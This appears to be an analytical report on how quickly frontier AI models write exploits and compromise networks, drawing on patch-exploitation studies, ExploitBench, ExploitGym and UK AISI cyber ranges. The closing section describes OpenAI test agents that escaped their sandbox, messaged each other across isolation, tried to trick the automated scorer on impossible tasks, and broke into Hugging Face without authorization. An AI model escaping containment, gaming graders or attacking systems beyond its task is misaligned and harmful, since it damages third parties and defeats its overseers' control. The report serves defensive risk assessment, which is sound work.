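The change is clearer for n-days. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, counting both zero-days and n-days, up from 10.5 in 2025. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 7 n-days a month, up from about 2.5. AI should help attackers with n-days first, because the patch shows them where to look. Google's researchers say only that it is possible that attackers use AI to analyze patches and published code.

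Growth in disclosures is a simpler explanation. An exploitation rate of one flaw in 431 implies about 7,600 disclosures a month in 2026. If January's 5,045 disclosures were typical of 2025, and attackers had kept exploiting the same share, the number of exploited flaws would still have risen from 10.5 to about 16 a month. That leaves only about two a month to be explained by faster or more numerous attackers. This estimate is rough, and one of Google's figures is evidence against it. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, a roughly fourfold increase in the monthly rate. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose much less, from 131 in January to 350 in August. So attackers seem to have become better at exploiting serious flaws, or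 more interested in them, unless Google raises a flaw's rating once attacks begin.

AI may also increase attacks indirectly, when defenders use it to find flaws that attackers then exploit. An AI research agent from Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven days. None of these groups needed AI to find the flaw, because Hacktron's agent had already found it. Google considers such cases an early indicator, but not yet a trend.

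There is still little direct evidence of attackers using AI. In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed attackers had developed with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that their own mistakes probably spoiled the attempt. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a later operation that turned new patches into attacks without a human operator. It also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online in October after the release of patches for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. None of them worked, and defenders had to check each one. Counting published exploits would therefore greatly overstate what AI has achieved.

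Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that there are two possible reasons zero-day attacks rose so little. Either AI models are not yet good enough to discover important zero-days in large numbers, or attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks secrecy is less likely. He leaves out a third possibility, that attackers may not have access to the models that are best at finding them. Google counts a zero-day only after someone has caught an attacker using it, so secrecy is hard to rule out with its data.

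## Firefox, Windows and Chrome: how fast a model writes exploits

Nobody knows how much of the nine days between SharePoint's first patch and the mass attacks went into writing an exploit. Laboratory tests can measure exploit writing directly. Researchers give an AI model a known flaw, time the model's work, and check whether its code takes control of the software. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its own models and has a commercial interest in how capable they look, but academic researchers designed two of the benchmarks.

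### Exploits from Firefox and Windows patches

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave several Claude models recent security patches and asked for attacks on the unpatched software. Eighteen of the patches fixed flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model received the change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access and no example of an attack.

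The researchers first asked for a proof of concept, here a file that crashed the unpatched engine but not the patched one. Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the 18 flaws. The fastest took about 12 minutes, 13 took no more than 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. The model then had to turn its crashes into exploits that could read a secret file outside the engine's reach. It did this for eight flaws, taking just under an hour for the fastest and roughly 12 hours for the slowest. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, exploited two.

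The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. It covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. All of them dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The model worked from compiled files, a partial reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions the patch changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. It could run programs on a test machine, but only with an ordinary user's permissions.

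Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash the machine. The first crash took 31 minutes and the last took less than six hours, and the crashes cost about $2,200 in total. The model went on to gain full control of the machine with eight of the flaws. Those exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never finished a full-control exploit.

Press accounts differ on how long the eight Windows exploits took. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* says the model delivered all of them within 18 hours, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* says the longest took about 5.7 hours. Axios' figure may refer to the crashes instead, because it is very close to the time of the last crash. The calculations below use 18 hours, the more conservative figure.

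These are best-case times. The researchers made three attempts on each flaw and counted the fastest. They also timed each flaw separately, so 18 hours is the time for the slowest of eight exploits developed in parallel, and developing them one after another would take longer. The Windows times exclude about two hours of computing to reconstruct the code beforehand. An attacker could also make several attempts and work on several flaws at once by paying for multiple copies of the model, but repeated attempts matter less for Mythos Preview than for earlier models. In 50 attempts on each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

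Microsoft's advisories had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches to install first could leave such a flaw unpatched for weeks.

### The race to install the patch

Xiao and colleagues compare the model's speed with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' machines automatically. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. In the table, an attacker with Mythos Preview starts work as soon as Microsoft releases a patch. The last row adds a team of human experts who work at a twentieth of the model's speed.

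| Time after the patch | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Attacker's tools finish reconstructing the code |
| 2.5 hours | Mythos Preview triggers its first crash |
| 20 hours | Mythos Preview finishes the last of eight exploits |
| 7 days | Autopatch has offered the patch to 90% of devices |
| 11 days | Autopatch forces devices to restart |
| 15 days | Human team finishes the same eight exploits |

The attacker with the model finishes six days before the patch reaches 90% of devices and ten days before the forced restart. In a company with 10,000 devices, 1,000 would still not have received the patch after a week, and others might have downloaded it without restarting. An attacker who needs only one exploit could start even earlier.

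The human team finishes four days after the forced restart, too late to use any of the exploits against this company. The model therefore matters most to organizations that already patch quickly. A company that takes 20 days to patch, which Sysdig says is typical, would be exposed to the human team for five days and to the model for 19.

The factor of 20 is an assumption, because nobody timed human experts on the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. A calendar month is 40 times as long as 18 hours, but a month of eight-hour working days is only about 160 hours, or nine times as long. Mandiant's figure may also include waiting. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took hours to write exploits that expert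 testers said would have taken them weeks. This evidence is compatible with a factor of 20 but only weakly supports any particular number.

Firefox users face a different problem, because Mozilla develops the browser in public. The fixes in the study appeared in its source code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit 18 days before the patched version of Firefox came out. An attack that day would have a time to exploit of −18 days and count as a zero-day, even though the attacker had worked from a public fix. But the researchers had already picked out the security fixes for the model, and an attacker would have to find them among the routine changes.

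Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Axios notes that testing and downtime keep many organizations from updating that fast. Hospitals and factories have the most trouble because medical devices and industrial control systems may allow updates only in fixed maintenance periods. To beat the attacker in the table, a company would have to install every patch within 20 hours.

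### Between an exploit and a campaign

An attacker with one of these exploits still has to find machines with the flaw, deliver the exploit to them, and avoid detection, none of which the test covered. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user, so the attacker must first get that access some other way. The Firefox exploits took control of the JavaScript engine running on its own. In the full browser, the attacker would also have to lure victims to a web page and escape the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

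Suppose these remaining steps take three days and the model doesn't speed them up. The human team's attack then takes 15 days plus 3, or 432 hours. With the model, it takes 18 hours plus 72, or 90 hours. That is 4.8 times as fast, but still nearly four days. Xiao and colleagues suggest that "N-hour" describes today's situation better than "N-day", which is fair for exploit development but not yet for a whole attack.

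Attackers who build on an earlier compromise, as in many of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, can move faster. Criminals who already hold an ordinary user's account on an unpatched Windows machine can use a new exploit as soon as it works. They avoid most of the three days because they don't have to find targets or deliver anything to them.

### ExploitBench: 41 flaws in Chrome's engine

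*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. It uses 41 patched flaws and gives the model the patch and the vulnerable source code for each. V8's own sandbox and other standard protections stay on. Automatic checks record which of 16 separate goals the model achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model has up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action.

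Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard version of the test, and on 16 in a second version that reminded the model to keep going or wrap up. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report a combined total of 21, which counts each flaw on which the model succeeded in at least one version. The model had six attempts at each flaw, three in each version.

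The other eight models could often crash the engine, and several gained some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached full code execution on one flaw using OpenAI's Codex tool, but not in the standard test. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, never escaped the sandbox.

Lee and Brumley also timed the runs that succeeded at each stage. Mythos Preview took an average of 38 minutes to trigger a flaw, 76 minutes to gain its first control inside the sandbox, and about two hours to reach beyond it. GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox in only two runs, which averaged nearly eight hours but used slightly fewer turns than Mythos Preview's. Much of the variation between models comes from how quickly each provider's servers respond, so an attacker's speed-up depends on the service as well as the model's skill.

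A run with Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws would come to about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of this kind. An exploit therefore costs much less than the reward, at least for someone who has access to the model and ignores the cost of setting up the tests.

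Some of the exploits surprised specialists. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters in a real attack because a failed attempt may alert the defender and leave no second chance. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

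V8's flaws are public, and write-ups of some exploits exist, so a model might have seen them in training. Lee and Brumley cannot rule this out, but they rearrange the engine's memory between checks, which defeats code that only repeats addresses from a published attack. They also warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks. The benchmark does not test whether an exploit works on a slightly different version of V8, gets past security software, or does anything useful once it runs. According to Cheng and colleagues, full code execution in V8 amounts to control of one browser tab, and Chrome has a further sandbox between that tab and the rest of the computer.

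### ExploitGym: 898 flaws in two hours each

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and more varied set of flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours and one attempt to take control of a test machine and retrieve a secret code. A second AI model reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

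In the baseline test, the researchers switched off standard protections such as V8's sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory. They later switched these protections back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved with the intended flaw | Solved with any flaw | Intended flaw, protections on | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 | 55 minutes |
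| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 | 51 minutes |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 | 18 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 | 51 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 22 minutes |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 63 minutes |

Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier. With the protections turned on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes and Opus 4.6 lost all of them. The baseline scores therefore greatly overstate what a model could do to a well-configured machine. But 45 exploits still worked, including 17 for V8 and three for the Linux kernel, which are among the hardest targets in common use.

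The scores understate the models' abilities in other respects. They leave out 69 tasks that Mythos Preview solved with a flaw other than the intended one, though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Many of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit. The benchmark's researchers told Epoch AI they thought 60–70% would allow code execution with protections off. If 65% do, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of all 898.

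The two-hour limit also held Mythos Preview back. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours and had not clearly leveled off. Opus 4.6's short average time in the table is misleading because the model solved only easy tasks.

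The comparison between models isn't perfectly even. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with only one of the two AI judges that checked the other models. In a trial against human experts, that judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unintended flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would belong only in the wider count. Low scores can also reflect reluctance rather than inability. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and Opus 4.7 often gave up early because it judged the flaw impossible to exploit.

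OpenAI and Anthropic removed their usual safety filters for approved researchers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the model had taken any action. The team used ordinary prompts and didn't try to evade the filters, which a determined attacker would do.

With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench and 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplied the patch, allowed three attempts, and included only flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. ExploitGym allowed one attempt and took many of its V8 flaws from automated testing, which finds many crashes that can't be exploited. We can't infer from either percentage how likely a model is to exploit the next flaw in Chrome.

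### When nobody supplies the flaw

All of these benchmarks start with a known flaw, so they measure the time needed to develop an exploit but not the time needed to find a zero-day. Carlini and colleagues describe cases where Mythos Preview had to do both. After several hours of scanning hundreds of files in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that could take over a server from the internet. It did this without human help after the initial request. But the flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the protections that would normally block such an attack did not apply to that part of the system.

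Linux was harder for Mythos Preview to exploit. The model found many flaws in the kernel, including some that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. A complete search can cost far more than the successful run. Carlini and colleagues spent nearly $20,000 on a thousand runs through the code of OpenBSD, another operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they couldn't have known in advance which run that would be.

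### Was the improvement overstated?

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues compared how well Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defenses.

The 181 successes are successful attempts, many of which probably relied on the same few flaws. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the document that reports its safety tests), gives results for a test on the same version of the browser. In that test, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to run its own code, and Opus 4.6 used one. Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in only 4.4% of attempts, but it still made at least partial progress in 85%, compared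 with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. The newer model did improve, but the ratio of 181 to 2 exaggerates how many more flaws it could exploit.

Epoch AI checked the claim more broadly by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

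Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and because scores on some older benchmarks were too close to the maximum to separate the models. Epoch AI has doubts about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws, partly because it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data.

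A seven-month lead would matter most if other developers needed much longer than that to catch up. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

### Later models

Anthropic's newer models have made smaller gains. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, says the model scored "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. In a test where models had to find flaws themselves, Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases and Mythos Preview in 76.7%.

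In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cybersecurity tests and did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox 147 test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes another version, available to vetted organizations.

Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity and that any such skill probably comes from general improvement. Carlini and colleagues likewise attributed Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a developer may end up with a model that can attack software without having trained it to do so.

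## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network

The exploit-writing tests end once an exploit works, so they leave out most of what an intruder does after getting in. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models on those later stages using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attacks. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's internal network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a person would need 20 hours to take over the whole network.

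### Inside The Last Ones

The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model starts with a connection to the network, so the test does not cover gaining initial access. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model starts without passwords and must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move between machines until it reaches a protected database. AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in a chain of 32 steps, so there is always a route to the database.

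A model's score is the average number of steps it completes. AISI separately counts the attempts that complete all 32, which matters because a model that always stopped at step 31 would score very well without ever reaching the database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives feedback on whether it has finished the whole task, but not on partial progress.

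Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, which are fragments of words. Both the text the model reads and the text it writes count toward the budget, so the model uses it up much faster than it would through its output alone. A full attempt with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

### Results from April to July 2026

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps per attempt over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts, making it the first model to complete the range. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts it finished.

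In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. The April version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its attempts didn't test its ability to attack the industrial part. By July, the best open-weight model AISI had tested was stalling at about step 11 of The Last Ones.

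None of these three AISI posts gives a running time for any attempt. They report steps and tokens, so the results show that a model can complete the attack but not whether it does so faster than a person.

### What repeated attempts are worth

An attacker who fails can try again, which raises the overall chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 30% success rate, the chance over five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. At the newer version's 60%, it is 84% over two attempts and 99% over five. Five full attempts would cost about $425 at the price of Opus 4.6.

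The 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts is very uncertain because it is based on only three successes in ten attempts. The Decoder first reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, which would lower the figure to 67%. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts between 29% and more than 99%.

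The attempts may not be independent either. Luck plays some part, since the same model both succeeded and failed on the same network, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar network doesn't know whether the model has any chance there. Suppose it succeeds in 60% of attempts at half of all companies and never at the other half, because their networks require something it can't do. The average success rate is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds at a randomly chosen company is only about half, and further attempts add almost nothing.

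Attempts that run out of tokens might succeed with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they compared on The Last Ones were still making progress near the 100-million-token limit. The newer Mythos Preview's average score leveled off below the maximum before reaching the limit, so starting again probably helps it more than continuing. The new attempts should still be long, because in the team's tests on software and mathematics, splitting a fixed budget among several short attempts helped least when the model worked in a persistent environment, as it does on a cyber range.

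In a real network, a failed attempt also leaves traces. It may crash a service, lock an account or set off an alarm, and the defender can then close the way in. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the defender notices half of all failed attempts, shuts the attacker out each time, and never catches a successful one. An attacker who makes up to five attempts, one after another, succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴), or about 46%. Allowing a hundred attempts instead of five would raise this by less than one percentage point. Running the attempts in parallel avoids the wait but leaves more traces at once.

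An attacker who doesn't care which company they compromise can instead try once at each of many, because an alarm at one rarely alerts the others. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten similar companies would compromise about three.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also tracks progress with a set of shorter exercises, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then uses these estimates to calculate the model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of exercise at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per exercise.

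In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to 2.8 hours in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 hours at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

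The exercises are almost too easy to measure the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its time horizon could be far longer than the longest exercise. Experts were timed on just over a third of the exercises, and the other lengths are estimates. The doubling time depends little on any one model, since leaving one out gives a value between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

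Other measurements show similar growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using a 50% success rate instead of 80%. For software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data collected by METR, a research nonprofit. The exact rate is uncertain, but the horizon almost certainly doubles in months rather than years.

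A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long it takes the model. A model with a four-hour horizon could spend ten minutes or ten hours on a task that takes a human four hours. The trend does show that models can take over longer and longer parts of an attack, and therefore more of the work that a faster model could shorten.

### Zero Energy: a harder range with published times

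AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reported the first running times, which were for a harder range. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range that AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's NCSC helped review the design. The range's Windows machines run security software and are split into three separately administered groups, for corporate, management and research use. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research group, and they started without a login to any of the three.

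| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. All twelve runs succeeded, but this doesn't prove that the model would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

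The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 4.7 million an hour. If cost is proportional to tokens, the fastest run used about 22 million, or roughly 4 million an hour. The fastest run therefore probably finished sooner because the model found a shorter route through the network, not because the servers ran faster.

The same rate allows a rough guess at the missing times for The Last Ones. At 4.7 million tokens an hour, an attempt that used the whole budget of 100 million would last about 21 hours, slightly longer than the 20 hours AISI estimates for a person. Other models run at other speeds, and a successful attempt can end well before using the whole budget, so the real times may be much shorter. Even at 21 hours, a model would finish sooner than an expert working eight hours a day, who would need until the third day, because the model can work through the night.

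For Zero Energy, by contrast, the reports give the model's time but no human time to compare it with. GPT-6.2 Astra can do this job in hours, but we don't know how much time that saves.

### Nobody was defending the network

AISI acknowledges that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alerts. It concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. Zero Energy adds automated protection on the machines, but no security team monitored them, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion.

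Judging by the running times, a security team that shut the intruder out within five hours of first access would have stopped all twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs. A team that took 15.4 hours would have stopped about half. A team as slow as Mandiant's 14-day median would have stopped none of them, and would also have been too late to stop the typical GPT-6 Astra run. However, a model that ignores alerts might be noticed much sooner than an intruder who is trying to stay hidden.

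Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave the models extra access to internal systems, so they began as if an attacker had already broken in. The times therefore exclude the break-in itself. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which customers cannot normally do. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later.

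Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy has no old, forgotten systems and no employees who can be tricked. It also lacks the cloud services that most companies use, though this could help or hinder an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warns that the test doesn't prove they can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or evade a capable security team.

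AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since Help Net Security notes that a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve their performance. But the success rate against a real company could be lower than 12 out of 12, because a security team could stop some attacks, whatever the model's skill.

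A major platform also differs from both ranges in that an attacker who controls the company's network may not have finished the attack. The times for Zero Energy are most informative for hosted services, where an intruder with administrative control may be close to customers' data. With an installed product such as SolarWinds' Orion, the attacker would still have to wait for testing and for the next release.

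AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside. If it publishes running times for both, the difference will give a first estimate of how long a model takes to break in.

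## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI agents break into a platform

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, which had no defenders and held nothing worth stealing, Hugging Face is a company with real customers and its own security team. Developers use it to store and share AI models and datasets, so it is both a hosted service and a distribution channel.

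### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, to measure how well its models could write exploits. For the test, it had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work and made the models less likely to refuse. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards in place, played a smaller part.

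Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead.

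The agents escaped their test environment through previously unknown flaws in an internal software service. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the same service. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the internal service and caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging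 Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC.

### The attack hour by hour

The table's hours start at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, when one of Hugging Face's production servers first returned secret credentials to an agent. This counts as a compromise because the agents had obtained protected data without permission, even though they could not yet run commands on that server.

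| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours from first access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | July 7, no time given | −101 to −77 |
| Agents reach the internet | July 8, 00:06 | −76.5 |
| Agents first request material from Hugging Face | July 8, no time given | −77 to −53 |
| Agents find the leaked credentials of 14 Hugging Face users | July 10, 09:41 | −19 |
| Hugging Face server returns secret credentials | July 11, 04:38 | 0 |
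| Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | July 11, 16:07 | 11.5 |
| Agents fully control a production machine | July 11, 19:53 | 15.3 |
| Agents receive data from a production database | July 11, evening | 11.5 to 19.4 |
| Agents gain administrative access to several server clusters | July 11, 22:43 | 18.1 |
| Private benchmark file reaches OpenAI's test environment | July 12, 17:28 | 36.8 |
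| Agents copy private source code | July 13, 00:50 | 44.2 |
| Agents' last recorded action | July 13, 14:14 | 57.6 |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | July 16, no time given | 115 to 139 |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | July 19, 12:03 | 199 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | July 20, no time given | 211 to 235 |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's report. The times for control of a production machine, administrative access and the last action come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

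The table doesn't include Hugging Face's first alert. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, the company writes only that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13, so it probably recognized and contained the attack on the same day.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records do not always agree. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over a sandbox on another company's servers and used it as a base. Hugging Face's records show them running commands there with full control at 04:01 on July 9, while OpenAI's put the first code execution at 08:30. OpenAI also says that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to gaining administrative access across several clusters in "under 13 hours". By Hugging Face's times, this took 6.6 hours. The difference may be because OpenAI counts until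 the agents had used that access to make changes in other clusters early on July 12.

### Hours or days?

| Clock | Start and end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First secret credentials to commands on several servers | 13 hours |
| Time to administrative access | First secret credentials to administrative access | 18 hours |
| Access-to-goal time | First secret credentials to private benchmark file | 37 hours |
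| Total attack time | Internet access to private benchmark file | 4.7 days |
| Dwell time | First secret credentials to Hugging Face's response | Less than 58 hours |
| Time until OpenAI's alert | Internet access to the alert of July 19 | 11.5 days |

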